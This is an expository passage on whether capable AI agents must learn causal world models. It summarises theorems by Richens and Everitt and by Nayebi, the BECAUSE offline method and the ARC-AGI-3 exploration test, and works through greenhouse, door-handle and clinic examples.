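This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the recordings showed interventions and the agents could run their own experiments later. They learned from the recordings how to find things out by experiment, and they could apply that method in a new situation. They would have been worse off if the expert had already known the answer and skipped the experiments, like the expert who always opened the box with the prize.

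Explanations also helped agents when two features always occurred together in training, so the data couldn't show which one mattered. An explanation that names the right feature is causal knowledge written as text. Language models are trained on a great deal of such text, including reports of experiments, so they have learned from more than correlations.

### Why a robust agent must know causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent already performs well after many changes to its environment, and ask what it must have learned.

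Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the plants in a greenhouse will wilt, and 0 otherwise. With the heating on, plants wilt 80% of the time, but an outside observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent that a share $q$ of greenhouses now have the heating on, and that in the rest someone has made sure that nothing wilts. The agent doesn't know which sort of greenhouse it will face. It should predict wilting if $0.8q$ is more than 1/2, so it changes its prediction at $q=0.625$. The observer, who sees only the predictions, can calculate the unknown rate:

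$$\frac{0.5}{0.625}=0.8.$$

The observer then repeats this with the heating off, where plants wilt 30% of the time. An agent that predicts well will say "no wilting" when every greenhouse has the heating off, so the observer mixes in greenhouses where everything wilts. If $q$ is the fraction of greenhouses with the heating off, the prediction changes when $1-0.7q=0.5$, or $q\approx0.714$, and the observer can calculate the 30% from this value. The observer has learned from the agent's choices alone that heating causes wilting and how much it raises the chance of it.

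Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions. They prove that, for almost every decision problem of a certain kind, the agent's choices determine the full causal diagram and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the reward, including those the agent can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it or flipping it.

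The agent's choices don't have to be perfect for an observer to recover an approximate causal model. If the greenhouse agent may fall short of the best expected reward by up to 0.05, it could change its prediction anywhere between $q=0.594$ and $q=0.656$. The observer's estimate of the 80% rate would then lie between 76% and 84%. In general, when the shortfall is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may also be missing from the recovered diagram. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

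The result has strict conditions. The agent's decision must affect the reward directly, not by changing the environment. This excludes MDPs, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof. The agent must also cope with interventions on every relevant variable, after being told what has changed. Such an agent already answers a huge number of causal questions correctly, so it's not very surprising that it has causal knowledge. It's more surprising that a single decision reveals so much, including how hidden variables affect one another.

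The proof doesn't explain how an agent could acquire this knowledge. Suppose a program learns from records in which diseases cause symptoms. The records might fit a model in which symptoms cause diseases equally well, but the two models give different predictions about what happens after someone treats the symptoms. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data can't show which direction is right, the program can't learn the causal model, and so can't reliably adapt. This agrees with the hierarchy theorem.

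### Agents that can reach many goals

An agent might instead stay in one environment and pursue many different goals there. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have learned how its actions change the environment.

Their proof also uses the point where the agent switches from one choice to another. For example, suppose a robot faces a door handle that works 70% of the time. Its goal is to try the handle 100 times and get either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A good agent will choose "more than $r$" when $r$ is 60 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 80. It switches when $r$ is about 70, which reveals the handle's success rate. An observer who repeats this test for every state, action and next state can recover the whole transition function, the table of probabilities that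 MDP planning uses.

Let $n$ be the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and let $\delta$ be its maximum failure rate compared with an optimal agent. For a transition with true probability $P$, the recovered estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 10%, an estimate of a 50% probability is accurate to within 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound is 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. A safety engineer would especially want the model to include rare accidents.

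The result depends on the agent having long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on its next step without revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best. Similarly, a bandit agent can give every patient in the clinic the better treatment without knowing either treatment's cure rate or why doctors used to prefer the other one.

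In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered an accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains this theoretically by proving a similar result for agents that do well on average and may choose randomly.

When an agent sets its own actions, the transition function gives the effects of those actions, so it is causal knowledge on Pearl's second level. But it doesn't necessarily show how variables affect one another at the same moment. A robot that controls the heating could learn how its actions change both the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading without learning which of the two affects the other. It would need to know which if someone warmed the thermometer by hand. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

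Nayebi proves that, except in deterministic environments, even a perfect transition function doesn't in general determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under another action on the same occasion. As in credit assignment, answering that requires assumptions about how the randomness on that occasion would have affected the other action's outcome.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state, which rules out the hidden factors that cause most of the problems in this field. Nayebi and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) both extend part of the argument to partially observed environments. In Nayebi's version, an agent that does well must remember enough of its history to tell apart situations that call for different predictions, but it doesn't have to identify the hidden factor or learn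 distinctions that its tasks never test.

Finally, an observer may be able to extract a model from an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't use that model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learned, but not from nothing

The theorems support Bareinboim's view that good decisions can require causal knowledge, but they give no reason to write that knowledge in by hand. Both theorems apply however the agent was trained. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't do well in all of them without one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond.

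Some methods learn the causal structure from recorded data but still rely on a few assumptions. In *BECAUSE*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024) present a program that searches offline data for a sparse set of links between states, actions and next states, then plans cautiously where the data are thin. They report better results than existing offline methods across 18 simulated tasks. The researchers did not have to supply the links, but they assumed that the links stay the same between training and use, and that the hidden factors have a fixed distribution. If a hospital's records violated those assumptions, the program could not detect this from the records alone.

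A capable agent could look for the missing information elsewhere. It could read the hospital's treatment guidelines, ask the doctors how they choose, or propose a small trial. A language model may already have learned in training that doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. The designers wouldn't need to supply a diagram in any of these cases, although the agent's assumptions could be wrong too.

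### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* introduced a test of exploration in which a program has to work out unfamiliar environments by acting in them. Humans can solve all of the environments.

A high score on such a test is evidence that a program can learn what its actions do without a hand-written causal diagram of the environment. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models did well on written tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning or repeating what they had read. Repetition is a much less plausible explanation for a high score in unfamiliar environments.

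The test reveals little about how the program handles hidden confounding, because the program chooses its own actions. To test that, researchers would have to give it records of actions someone else chose, such as those from the clinic in earlier sections and its twin, whose records are identical. If a coin flip decides which clinic the program faces, even the most capable program can't choose the better treatment more than half the time on average from the records alone.

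The program could almost always tell the original clinic from its twin by treating ten patients. If it gave them all treatment 0, the chance that at least one recovered would be 99.4% in the original clinic and zero in the twin. A good program would request this trial or information about how the doctors chose treatments.
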